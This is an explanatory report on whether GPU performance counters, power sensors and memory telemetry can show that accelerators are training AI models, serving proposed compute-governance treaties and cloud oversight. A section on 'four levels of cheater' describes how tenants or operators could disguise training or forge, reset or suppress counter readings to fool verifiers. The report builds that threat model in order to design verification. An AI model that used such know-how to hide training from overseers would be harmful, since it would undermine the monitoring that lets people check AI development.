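# Accelerator Performance Counters and Memory Telemetry as Evidence of AI Training

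## What accelerator counters are and who reads them

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and NVIDIA dominates the GPU market. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another kind. Circuits on the chip, called counters, count how often its parts are busy and how much data moves between them, while sensors measure its power draw and temperature. Data-center staff collect these readings, known as telemetry, at intervals to find faults and check whether expensive hardware is sitting idle. More recently, AI governance researchers have asked whether an outsider could use the same readings to tell that a chip is training a new model rather than running an existing one.

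### What the readings measure

An accelerator's compute units consist of thousands of small arithmetic lanes that apply one instruction to many numbers at once. The accelerator also has matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores. These only multiply blocks of numbers and add up the products, but they do so far faster than the general lanes. The main memory, usually high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor, holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Fast links connect the accelerator to other accelerators, and a separate link, PCIe, connects it to the host, the ordinary computer that gives it work. The host launches that work as a series of programs called kernels, each of which does one job, such as multiplying two matrices.

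Matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, according to workload analyses cited in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026). Training and inference (the use of a finished model) both rely on it, so a busy matrix unit suggests AI work but doesn't show which kind.

A performance counter is a hardware register that goes up by one each time a particular event occurs, such as a clock cycle in which a matrix unit is active. Software reads the register twice and divides the difference by the number of cycles in between. If a chip runs 1.5 billion cycles in a second and its matrix units are active in 600 million of them, its tensor activity for that second is 40%.

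A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as current or temperature, into a number, and its accuracy depends on its calibration and the period over which it averages. A counter gives an exact count of one narrow kind of event, whereas a power sensor responds to everything the chip does. A verifier can check a power reading with a meter on the supply cable but cannot count the chip's cycles from outside. The literature uses "counter" loosely. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists nine "counters" sampled once a second, two of which, power draw and temperature, come from sensors.

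### Training steps and inference

Training repeats a three-part step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the accelerator runs a batch of examples through the model's layers and measures how far the output is from the right answer. In the backward pass, it works back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer update then uses the gradients to adjust the weights and reduce the error.

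Rahman and Tajdari estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the two together take about three times as much as a forward pass alone on the same data. The optimizer update adds little arithmetic, but it must read and write every weight, along with the running averages that most optimizers keep for each weight. When a training run spans many accelerators, they must also exchange gradients over their links.

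Inference has no backward pass and no weight update. In a language model, it has two phases. During prefill, the accelerator can process all the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) in parallel, in large matrix multiplications, because they are available from the start. During decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and the accelerator has to fetch the weights from memory again for each new token.

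Engineers describe the contrast between prefill and decode by arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte moved to or from memory. It is high in prefill and low in decode, although operators can raise it in decode by generating answers for many users at once, so that each fetch of the weights is used for all of them. Decode's low intensity tends to make it look unlike training. Prefill is harder to tell apart from training because it is a forward pass over many tokens, which is how every training step begins.

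### Why anyone wants this evidence

The demand for this evidence comes from proposals to regulate large training runs, which occupy hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that governments use this footprint to check whether domestic companies and other governments comply with rules on training.

The design relies on snapshots of model weights rather than counters. Firmware, the vendor's low-level software that runs inside the accelerator, would occasionally save a copy of the weights in memory, and the developer would later have to show inspectors which training run had produced them. But accelerators also do other work, such as climate modeling, and Shavit saw no straightforward way to determine whether a given chip was running a training job or something exempt. Some chips would have to go without the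 logging firmware until someone found a way, which telemetry might provide.

A later proposal depends even more on the distinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual measure of a run's size) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could still use existing models, so monitoring would start with working out whether accelerators are doing inference or training.

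The draft's article on chip use allows for inspectors, cameras, on-chip mechanisms, reruns of declared workloads, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If none of this gives enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off. An operator who had broken no rule would therefore still have to do so if the evidence were too weak.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a different reader, the companies that rent accelerators to many developers. These companies could keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut customers off. Its case study was US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations until the order was repealed in January 2025.

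Cloud providers already hold much of the relevant data. They routinely record billing, power consumption and network traffic, and some also record the utilization of accelerator cores and memory bandwidth. They typically cannot inspect a customer's code or training data. Heim and colleagues describe estimating how much arithmetic a customer has used by multiplying utilization by the hardware's peak speed and the time in use.

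Operators might want such evidence too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) argues that developers will be tempted to break a rule if they suspect their rivals are breaking it, and that verifiable reports of everyone's hardware use would ease that pressure.

### The path of a reading

Between an event on the chip and a verifier's conclusion, a reading passes through several pieces of hardware and software, and different parties control them. On an NVIDIA accelerator the path looks roughly like this:

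| Stage | What happens there | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A matrix unit is active for one cycle | Whoever runs the program: tenant or operator |
| Counter register | The count goes up by one | The vendor designs the circuit; privileged host software may be able to reset it |
| Firmware | A processor inside the accelerator gathers readings | The vendor, which signs the firmware |
| Driver | Software in the host's operating-system kernel requests the reading | Whoever administers that operating system |
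| Library | NVML or DCGM passes the reading to other programs | The same administrator |
| Monitoring program | It polls the library, then stores and sends the results | Usually the operator |
| Verifier | It receives the record and interprets it | The verifier |

NVML, NVIDIA's basic management library, reports readings such as utilization, memory used, power and temperature. DCGM, NVIDIA's data-center monitoring software, adds more detailed readings, including tensor activity and DRAM activity (the share of cycles in which main memory is moving data). Developers use a third set of tools, the Nsight profilers, to tune individual programs.

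The firmware stage is the hardest to inspect. Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed part of it for the H100, a data-center GPU, by intercepting traffic between NVIDIA's software and the chip (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). A small processor called the GSP handles initialization and resource management. The driver sends it firmware at start-up, and a separate security processor checks NVIDIA's digital signature before the firmware can run. After that, the GSP communicates only with the driver. The GSP's role suggests that telemetry takes this route, but NVIDIA leaves much of the design undocumented.

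If the inference is right, an operator cannot easily rewrite the firmware, but every reading it releases goes directly to software that the operator can rewrite. NVIDIA even publishes the source code of its operating-system kernel modules. The chip's confidential-computing mode encrypts the channel between GSP and driver to protect a customer's data from the host. This helps a verifier little, because the encryption ends at the driver, in the customer's virtual machine.

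### Four levels of cheater

How far a verifier can trust a reading depends on how much of this path the cheater controls. The weakest cheater is a tenant, a customer who rents accelerators and wants to hide training from the cloud provider. Rahman and Tajdari define a tenant as controlling its own programs but not the host's operating system, the software that divides the host among customers, or the hardware. A tenant can change what happens on the chip by slowing the training down or mixing it with other work, but it can't stop the provider's instruments from recording the result.

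In some rental arrangements, the tenant can control the GPU's driver. Gu and colleagues, for example, passed a whole GPU through to a virtual machine and ran NVIDIA's driver inside it. With this setup, a provider would have to rely on readings from outside the virtual machine, such as power and network traffic.

An operator who controls the drivers can falsify counter readings without disguising anything on the chip. The operator runs the operating system, the libraries and usually the monitoring program, and can replace the true number at any of those stages. Monfared and colleagues say that a privileged host can also reset, forge or suppress the counters on the device itself.

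An operator who also controls the firmware can falsify a reading before it leaves the accelerator. Vendor signatures on firmware make this harder, because the operator then needs a flaw in the signature check, a stolen key or the vendor's help. Shavit takes seriously the possibility that a state might collude with a chipmaker on firmware that has a hidden way to disable logging. A company that runs accelerators it designed, as Google does with its TPUs, is both operator and vendor.

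The strongest cheater can tamper with the hardware by opening the package, extracting keys or interfering with a sensor. NVIDIA does not claim that its confidential computing withstands attacks that open the chip. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's signature checks and its attestation (a signed statement of which firmware the chip is running), and relies on inspectors to find the damage that most such attacks leave.

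Controlling the path that readings take to the verifier is separate from knowing the verifier's test. A tenant who has obtained the verifier's classifier, a white-box evader, may be harder to catch than an operator who has not. In Shavit's account, all of these cheaters break the rule only if they can still appear to comply. An operator who stops sending readings gives the verifier a reason to investigate.

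### Three separate questions

A verifier with a file of readings has to determine whether they are true, whether they distinguish training from other work, and whether they cover all of the operator's accelerators. Good evidence on one point cannot make up for a failure on another.

Whether a counter reading can be trusted depends on the path it takes to the reader and who controls that path. Monfared and colleagues note that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log of its own use. Gathering and signing readings inside protected hardware would help, but it would not settle how to interpret an accurate reading.

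Researchers can use machines that nobody has tampered with to study whether counter readings distinguish training from other workloads. Rahman and Tajdari did this, and they state that their results hold only if the operator cannot forge the readings. The answer also depends on the legal definition of training. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, but a language model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which looks like ordinary inference in the counter readings.

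Counters do little to ensure that monitoring covers every accelerator, because undeclared accelerators send no readings. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP. They expect data centers with 10,000 accelerators to be fairly easy to find and those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

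A verifier can inspect a random sample of the chips on the list instead of all of them. Shavit estimated that, with ten million accelerators worldwide, about 232,000 random inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end. That estimate assumes the list is complete, but hundreds of thousands of accelerators were already on the market in 2023. Many of them lacked the necessary security features, and governments may be unable to locate some of them.

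## What the vendors' documents say the counters report

NVIDIA's three sets of tools are NVML, DCGM and the Nsight profilers. The more detailed tools need more privileges or disturb the workload more. NVML works on nearly any NVIDIA GPU, but DCGM's hardware counters, which NVIDIA calls profiling fields, need a data-center model. Developers usually run the Nsight profilers only for short sessions.

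| Tool | What one reading covers | Interval | Privileges | Cost to the workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVML | The whole GPU | 20 milliseconds to 1 second, depending on the reading | An ordinary user account, for most readings | Slight |
| DCGM profiling fields | The whole GPU, or one partition of it | 1 second by default, 100 milliseconds at the shortest | Administrator | "Low", according to NVIDIA, which gives no figure |
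| Nsight Systems | The whole GPU | 0.1 milliseconds by default | Administrator | Depends on the sampling rate and on how much the session records |
| Nsight Compute | One kernel | One set of results per kernel | Administrator | High, because it may run each kernel many times |

### NVML's basic readings

GPU utilization is the best-known reading and the easiest to misread. NVIDIA's reference page *nvmlUtilization_t* defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel was running. The period lasts between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the product. An H100 has 132 compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs). A kernel that kept only one SM busy for the whole period would still produce a reading of 100%.

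Memory utilization has the same weakness. It is the percentage of time that some program was reading or writing main memory, so it doesn't show how full the memory is or how fast data is moving. NVML reports the memory in use separately, in bytes.

NVML also measures traffic over PCIe, the link to the host, in kilobytes per second. According to NVIDIA's *Device Queries*, each request reads a byte counter over a 20-millisecond interval. A monitoring program that makes one request per second therefore covers only 2% of the time and can easily miss a short burst.

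*Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from RWTH Aachen University, where a 46-second job ran on a GPU that was polled every 90 seconds. The older PCIe readings never rose above 1. A newer set of counters, which adds up traffic continuously, recorded 13 and 22 MiB per second in the two directions, but the figures arrived one polling interval late.

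NVML also reports temperature, clock speeds and power. It can break utilization down by process, which would help a cloud provider see which program was using the GPU, but NVIDIA does not support this on partitioned GPUs. The basic PCIe reading is unavailable inside virtual machines that share a GPU through NVIDIA's vGPU software.

### DCGM's profiling fields

DCGM's readings measure hardware activity more directly. Two of them are defined in terms of warps, which are groups of 32 threads that an SM runs together. The definitions below come from *Profiling*, NVIDIA's guide to these DCGM fields. Each value is an average over the sampling interval.

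| Reading | Definition | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics engine activity | Share of time in which any part of the graphics or compute engines was active | 0 to 1 |
| SM activity | Share of time in which an SM had at least one active warp, averaged over all SMs | 0 to 1 |
| SM occupancy | Warps present on the SMs, as a share of the most they can hold | 0 to 1 |
| Tensor activity | Share of cycles in which the matrix units' pipeline was active | 0 to 1 |
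| DRAM activity | Share of cycles in which main memory was sending or receiving data | 0 to 1 |
| FP64, FP32 and FP16 activity | Share of cycles in which the general arithmetic pipeline for that number format was active | 0 to 1 |
| PCIe traffic | Data sent and data received over the link to the host, as two readings | Bytes per second |
| NVLink traffic | Data sent and data received over the links to other GPUs, as two readings | Bytes per second |

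SM activity corrects the main fault of GPU utilization, because a kernel running on one of 132 SMs would score under 1%. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*, which documents the institute's monitoring dashboard, treats SM activity as the primary signal of computation. Wassermann and colleagues compared four weeks of utilization readings with power draw on 208 H100s at Aachen. Power draw had a correlation of 0.79 with traditional GPU utilization and 0.95 with SM utilization, which the newer counters measure.

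An active SM may not be computing anything, because a warp waiting for data from memory counts as active. NVIDIA describes an SM activity value of 0.8 or more as necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the GPU.

Tensor activity is the most useful single reading for a verifier, but it is averaged over SMs as well as over time. A value of 0.2 could come from a fifth of the SMs being fully busy for the whole interval, all of them being fully busy for a fifth of it, or anything in between. SM activity can help distinguish these cases.

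NVIDIA's demonstration on an A100, the H100's predecessor, shows how the averaging works. A test program multiplied matrices continuously, and tensor activity settled at about 0.93. The first reading was only 0.53, probably because the work began partway through that second. A single reading from real work would be just as ambiguous. DRAM activity stayed at 0.000 throughout, evidently because the test data fit in the small, fast memories on the chip, so high tensor activity does not require heavy traffic to main memory.

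DCGM can also break down tensor activity by type of arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, which catalogs everything DCGM can report, has separate entries for integer, half-precision and double-precision matrix operations. Heavy integer use would point toward inference, because operators often compress weights into integers to run a model, but developers seldom train large models with integer arithmetic. Half-precision use would do little to distinguish training from inference, because both use it.

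NVIDIA's documents conflict on whether byte counts for NVLink, which carries traffic between GPUs, include protocol headers, the addressing information that travels with each packet. The profiling guide says the counts exclude headers, while the field catalog says they include them. A verifier who wanted to compare NVLink traffic on a particular chip with the amount of gradient data a training run should exchange would need to find out whether the counts on that chip include headers.

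Since driver version 418.43, reading any of these counters on Linux has required administrator privileges, and DCGM's background service must run with the same privileges. Cluster staff often sample more slowly than DCGM allows. *DCGM Metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source cluster-management toolkit Omnia, gives a default interval of 10 seconds, and the Aachen cluster recorded one reading a minute.

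### Newer counters in NVML and the effect of clock speed

NVIDIA also provides much of this detail in NVML through an interface called GPM (GPU Performance Monitoring), which works on Hopper, the H100's generation, and later ones. Software takes a sample at the start of a period and another at the end, and the library calculates the metrics from the pair, as NVIDIA's *GPM Functions* describes. The samples must be at least 100 milliseconds apart, according to Wassermann and colleagues, but the counters run continuously in between, so a brief spike still contributes to the average.

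Wassermann and colleagues found that some of the percentages were misleading. On the H100s, SM utilization could often exceed GPU utilization, which they had not expected because an SM can only be busy while a kernel is running. GPU utilization is a share of time, whereas SM utilization is a share of clock cycles. A GPU slows its clock when idle, so idle time counts for less in SM utilization.

Suppose a GPU works for half a second at 1,980 MHz and idles for the other half at 345 MHz. It runs 990 million cycles while working and about 173 million while idle. If every SM was busy during the first half, SM utilization, as a share of cycles, is 85%, although the GPU worked for only 50% of the time. Tensor utilization also appeared to depend on the clock this way, and DCGM's tensor activity is a share of cycles too.

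The researchers measured the distortion by comparing GPM's figures with those from Nsight Compute on a chemistry program, a linear-algebra benchmark and a suite of scientific codes. Before correction, SM utilization differed by 28 percentage points on average, and SM occupancy by 9. Correcting the figures with clock readings collected at the same time reduced the differences to 2.3 points and 1 point. None of the programs was an AI training run, and the comparison did not cover tensor or DRAM readings. Still, a verifier who sets a threshold on tensor activity should also record clock speeds, because a change in clock speed could otherwise be mistaken for a change in workload.

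Running totals are another recent addition. In January 2026, Wassermann and colleagues wrote that users could not retrieve GPM's raw counts. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* now lists several counts that run from the last reboot, including cycles in which the matrix units were active and bytes sent over PCIe and NVLink. DCGM's catalog has a similar group, but it has no count for main memory.

Running totals suit a verifier who cannot poll constantly. Two readings a day apart would give the day's average tensor activity, even if samples in between were lost. However, the total does not show how activity varied between readings, and that pattern may be what distinguishes training from serving user requests. The total also resets to zero after a reboot, so the verifier would need a reliable record of reboots.

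### Separating reads from writes

DRAM activity combines reads from main memory with writes to it. Decode mostly reads, whereas an optimizer update also writes heavily, so separate read and write figures would give a verifier a clue that the combined figure does not.

GPM does not appear to separate reads from writes to main memory, because it reports memory traffic as a single percentage of the theoretical maximum bandwidth. DCGM and GPM do report the two directions separately for PCIe and NVLink, but these links carry data between the GPU and other devices, not between the GPU's processor and its own memory.

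Nsight Systems does separate reads and writes over time, plotting the bandwidth of each as its own series. By default it takes 10,000 samples a second, a thousand times as many as DCGM at its fastest setting. If an optimizer update lasts 50 milliseconds, Nsight Systems would record about 500 points during it, while DCGM would blend the update with at least 50 milliseconds of other work. Nsight Systems also distinguishes protocol overhead from user data on NVLink, which could help resolve the discrepancy over headers.

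Nsight Compute can report how many bytes a single kernel read from main memory and how many it wrote, along with hundreds of other measurements. The hardware cannot count everything at once, so Nsight Compute often saves the contents of memory, runs the kernel, restores the memory and runs the kernel again with different counters switched on. The results are detailed enough to identify many kernels by their behavior, but a job profiled this way runs far more slowly than normal.

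Neither profiler was designed to monitor a data center for months. NVIDIA recommends starting with DCGM to find a GPU that is behaving oddly and then using a profiler to find out why. A verifier could similarly collect DCGM readings continuously on every machine and run occasional short Nsight sessions on a few. The operator would have to accept that profiling slows the workload and that the traces reveal a good deal about how the developer's software works.

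### A worked example

Suppose an H100 shows a DRAM activity of 0.60 and a tensor activity of 0.45 over one second. Converting these shares into quantities requires the chip's peak speeds. The usual figures for the version of the H100 in large servers are 3.35 terabytes per second for main memory and 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit matrix arithmetic.

For memory, the estimate is 0.60 × 3.35, or about 2 terabytes per second, enough to read the chip's entire 80 gigabytes of memory 25 times a second. NVIDIA puts the highest DRAM activity achievable in practice at about 0.8, so the GPU was moving data at roughly three-quarters of its practical maximum. The estimate assumes that every active cycle moves a full load of data, and it does not separate reads from writes.

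For arithmetic, 0.45 × 989 gives about 445 trillion operations per second. This is best read as an upper limit, because the advertised peak assumes a particular clock speed and a chip under heavy load often runs slower. In NVIDIA's A100 demonstration, tensor activity was 0.93 and the advertised peak was 312 trillion, so the same method would predict about 290 trillion operations per second. The test program achieved about 253 trillion, 13% less. If the H100 fell short by the same proportion, the true figure would be about 390 trillion.

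The number format makes a bigger difference. Compared with its peak for 16-bit numbers, the H100's peak is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers and half as high with TF32, a format that NVIDIA designed as a faster substitute for 32-bit arithmetic. The same tensor activity of 0.45 could therefore correspond to between about 220 trillion and 890 trillion operations per second. DCGM's separate counters for types of matrix operation only partly narrow this range.

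Dividing the arithmetic by the memory traffic gives an arithmetic intensity of about 220 operations per byte, assuming 16-bit numbers. This is high enough to make pure decode for a single user very unlikely, but it fits training, prefill, decode for many users at once, or a mixture. The GPU could also have alternated within the second between kernels heavy in arithmetic and kernels heavy in memory traffic, with no single kernel having an intensity near 220. The two readings also don't show whether the program had a backward pass, changed any weights, or did arithmetic that served any purpose.

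The counters are more useful for estimating scale. Heim and colleagues' method for estimating a customer's total arithmetic gives very different answers depending on which utilization reading is used. At 445 trillion operations per second each, 1,000 H100s would need about 26 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. If the verifier instead used a GPU utilization reading of 100%, the same machines would appear to reach that limit in under 12 days. The 26-day figure is much closer to the truth, though it still counts all matrix arithmetic, not just training.

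### Missing, blank and zero values

A gap in the record can have several innocent causes, which a verifier needs to know before treating the gap as suspicious. The simplest is that the chip does not offer the reading. NVIDIA supports DCGM's profiling fields on data-center products from Volta onward, under Linux, and GPM only from Hopper onward. A field listed in the catalog may still be unavailable on a particular GPU. For example, one group of NVLink totals requires fifth-generation NVLink, and the H100 has the fourth generation.

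On some older chips, DCGM cannot collect certain pairs of readings at the same time, such as SM activity and tensor activity on the V100. When a user requests both, the software alternates between groups of counters and estimates each reading from the periods when its group was being measured. NVIDIA warns that this produces zeros at high sampling rates, and in a stored record these zeros look the same as those from an idle chip.

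Profilers cause a different kind of gap. DCGM and the Nsight tools compete for the same counter hardware, so NVIDIA tells administrators to pause DCGM's profiling fields before a developer starts a profiling session. During the pause, DCGM publishes blank values. The pause applies to everything DCGM's background service collects on the machine, including data from GPUs the developer is not using. A blank can be distinguished from a zero if the monitoring program stores it as a blank rather than as a number.

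GPM may avoid the problem on newer chips, since Wassermann and colleagues saw no interference while other profiling tools were running. A treaty or contract could then require GPM readings to continue during profiling sessions, and require an explanation for any that are missing.

When a GPU is partitioned, DCGM still calculates activity for the whole device as a share of all its compute resources, including those that no partition uses. In NVIDIA's example, an administrator divides a GPU with 98 available SMs into two partitions of 42 SMs each. Both partitions are almost 99% active, but the reading for the device is 84.5%. Someone who did not know about the partitions could conclude that the GPU was idle part of the time.

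Between June and July 2026, NVIDIA renamed its tensor reading from PROF_PIPE_TENSOR_ACTIVE to PROF_TENSOR_UTIL_RATIO but kept the same identifying number, 1004. Long-term records should therefore store the number and the software version as well as the name.

### How often the power sensor measures

Power is the easiest reading for a verifier to check from outside, so the quality of the chip's own power reading matters. NVML reports power in milliwatts for the GPU and associated circuitry such as its memory. NVIDIA describes the value as a one-second average on most chips from the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper, onward, but as instantaneous on the A100.

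Independent tests on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs suggest that these descriptions are incomplete. The researchers ran programs with known patterns of power use and compared the sensor's readings with those from an external meter. On the A100 and the H100, they found that the sensor measured power during only roughly 25 of every 100 milliseconds, so the chip's activity in the other 75 had no effect on the reading.

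This hardly matters for a steady workload, but it can matter when power rises and falls quickly. For example, a GPU that repeatedly draws 700 watts for 25 milliseconds and then 200 watts for 75 milliseconds averages 325 watts, but the sensor will show 700 if it samples during the peaks and 200 if it samples during the troughs. In most real workloads the pattern drifts relative to the sensor's sampling, so the errors partly cancel over minutes, but any single reading can still be wrong.

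A longer averaging period smooths the readings but doesn't necessarily fill gaps in the sensor's measurements. NVIDIA's description of the one-second average does not specify how much of that second the sensor measures. The same uncertainty applies to the energy total listed in NVIDIA's catalog, a count of the millijoules used since the driver last started. Wassermann and colleagues derived power from this total and treated it as a continuous count. Using the total avoids losing data between polls, but the total is only as complete as the measurements it is based on.

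The built-in sensor is therefore adequate for showing that a GPU was under heavy load for hours. It is much weaker evidence about the phases within a training step, which can last less than a tenth of a second.

### Other makers' chips

NVIDIA's documentation is a poor guide to accelerators in general. AMD is NVIDIA's main competitor in data-center GPUs, and the *List of Available Metrics* for its monitoring software includes no working equivalent of tensor activity. It lists the matrix-unit reading, GPU_MMA_ACTIVITY, as deprecated and supported on no platform, and PCIe traffic as an upcoming feature.

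| Maker | Matrix-unit activity | Traffic to and from the host |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, through DCGM | Share of cycles | Bytes per second in each direction |
| AMD, through its monitoring software | Deprecated and unsupported | Upcoming |
| Google (TPU) | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon Web Services (Trainium) | Not checked | Not checked |
| Huawei (Ascend) | Not checked | Not checked |

The maker may still publish a reading marked "Not checked." AMD's entries describe its monitoring software rather than its chips, and its developer profilers may read counters that the monitoring software does not.

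The difference still matters for any rule meant to apply across vendors. A classifier that depends on tensor activity could run on an H100 with standard monitoring software, but AMD's standard monitoring software has no direct counterpart for that input. The verifier would have to ask AMD to restore the reading, obtain it through a profiler, or use measurements such as power that do not depend on any one maker's counters.

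## What calculation says training must do to the counters

A model's size and the number of tokens it processes largely determine how much arithmetic an accelerator does and how much data it moves. Anyone who also knows the chip's peak speeds can therefore estimate the readings that training and inference should produce. These estimates rest on several assumptions, but they help show which differences between the two are inherent to training and which can be shrunk by ordinary engineering choices.

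### Counting operations and bytes

A forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) uses this standard estimate for inference. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so training takes about 6 in total. These figures leave out attention, which compares tokens with one another and adds noticeable arithmetic when texts are long.

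Some training runs do extra computation to save memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, and storing all of them takes a lot of memory. Developers often store a few and recompute the rest, which amounts to a second forward pass. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), which presents a system for training models too large for GPU memory, counts 8 operations per parameter per token when activations are recomputed.

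The traffic from an optimizer update depends on the optimizer. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Developers usually do the matrix arithmetic with 16-bit numbers and keep a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight for the update. With 32-bit gradients, one update moves these bytes for each parameter:

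| Item | Bytes read | Bytes written |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 0 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 4 |
| Running average of its square | 4 | 4 |
| 16-bit copy of the weight | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The total is 30 bytes per parameter. *ZeRO-Infinity* calculates about 32 by assuming that the update reads 16 bytes of optimizer data once and writes them once. The update takes perhaps a dozen arithmetic operations per parameter, all on the general lanes, so the matrix units are idle while it runs.

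### One training step on an H100

Suppose a single H100 trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 65,536 tokens per step. The model has 20 layers and represents each token internally as 2,048 numbers. The chip's peak speeds are 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for arithmetic and 3.35 terabytes per second for memory. The program reaches 40% of the peak arithmetic speed and does not recompute activations.

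The step requires 6 × 10⁹ × 65,536 operations, or about 3.9 × 10¹⁴. At 40% of peak, the chip does about 396 trillion operations per second, so the arithmetic takes about 1 second. The update moves 30 GB. That takes 9 milliseconds at the advertised memory speed, or 11 milliseconds at 80% of that speed, which NVIDIA gives as the practical maximum.

During the 10-millisecond update, DRAM activity rises to about 0.8 and tensor activity falls to almost nothing. But averaged over one second, the update adds only about 0.009 to DRAM activity and lowers tensor activity by about 1%. Each step lasts about as long as the sampling interval, so nearly every reading includes one update and successive readings look alike.

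The forward and backward passes move more data than the update. *ZeRO-Infinity*'s memory formula implies about 43 GB of activations for this model, excluding the attention scores, which newer software does not need to store. If the forward pass writes and reads the activations once, and the backward pass reads them again and writes and reads gradients of the same size, the total is about 215 GB. With the weights and the update, the step moves roughly 250 GB, which gives a DRAM activity of just under 0.08. The real value could be several times higher because kernels often read the same data more than once.

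Faster sampling makes the update easier to detect. At DCGM's shortest interval of 100 milliseconds, DRAM activity would be about 0.15 in an interval containing the update and 0.07 in the others. But if DRAM activity were 0.3 during the rest of the step, the update would raise it only to about 0.36, and ordinary variation might hide the difference.

The update is easier to see when each GPU processes fewer tokens between updates. It takes about 1% of the step with 65,536 tokens and would take about 7% with 8,192. Making the model larger would not make the update easier to see, because the arithmetic and the update traffic both grow in proportion to the number of parameters.

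Large training runs often weaken the signal further by dividing the optimizer's work among GPUs. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) describes a widely used method in which each GPU updates only its share of the parameters and then receives the rest from the other GPUs. With eight GPUs, each GPU in this example would move under 4 GB in about a millisecond to update its share, so the runs that most concern a regulator could have the faintest updates.

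Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, instead make the update larger relative to the arithmetic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active for each token. The amount of arithmetic depends on the active parameters, but the updates have to cover all 501.3 billion. For the same number of tokens per update, the update is therefore about 21 times as large, relative to the arithmetic, as in a model that uses all its parameters for every token.

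### Prefill and decode on the same chip

Prefilling 65,536 tokens takes a third of the arithmetic of the training step, so at 40% of peak it finishes in a third of a second. While it runs, the matrix units are as busy as in training.

Prefill's memory readings are also close to those of training. If prefill writes and reads its activations once, it moves about 88 GB in a third of a second, or roughly 265 GB per second, compared with about 250 GB per second for the training step. Running prefill continuously would produce one-second averages very similar to those of training.

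Decode is quite different, at least for a small model. With a batch size of 32, the chip adds one token to each of 32 answers per step. Each step, it must read 2 GB of weights, which takes 0.6 milliseconds at full memory speed. In that time it does 64 billion operations, about 11% of what it could do at peak.

This estimate leaves out the KV cache, the stored results from earlier tokens that attention needs at every step. For this model, the cache takes about 164 KB per token. If each of the 32 texts is 1,000 tokens long, the chip must read 5.2 GB of cache as well as the weights. A step then takes about 2.2 milliseconds, and the arithmetic rate falls to 3% of peak.

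The cache limits how much larger batches help decode, because each additional answer needs its own cache. For this model and 1,000-token texts, decode could not exceed about 4% of peak, however large the batch. Without the cache, a batch of about 118 would bring decode up to the 40% assumed for training.

Larger models can avoid this limit. The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the layer's width, while the cache grows only in proportion to the width. Many newer models also have more compact caches. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that making the cache five times smaller raises the theoretical maximum for a 13-billion-parameter model on eight TPUs from 923 to 3,757 tokens per second at a batch size of 64. The calculation ignores limits on memory capacity. A large model that serves many users at once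 may therefore show much higher tensor activity than the small model here.

### Where the predicted readings overlap

The table gives estimates for the example model. The tensor figures take into account NVIDIA's A100 demonstration, in which tensor activity was somewhat higher than the share of peak arithmetic throughput the chip achieved.

| Reading | Training | Prefill | Decode, batch size 32 | Overlap |
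|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor activity | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.12 | Training and prefill |
| DRAM activity | At least 0.08 on average, about 0.8 during the update | At least 0.08 | Up to about 0.8 | Training and prefill, except during the update |
| Memory used | About 24 to 63 GB | About 15 GB, or nearly all of it if the software reserves memory | About 7 GB, or nearly all of it if the software reserves memory | All three, depending on the software |
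| Traffic to other GPUs | None on one GPU; about 3.5 GB per step in each direction with eight | None on one GPU; about 19 GB per 65,536 tokens if eight GPUs share each layer | None on one GPU; about 9 MB per step if eight GPUs share each layer | All three on one GPU; volume alone is ambiguous on several |

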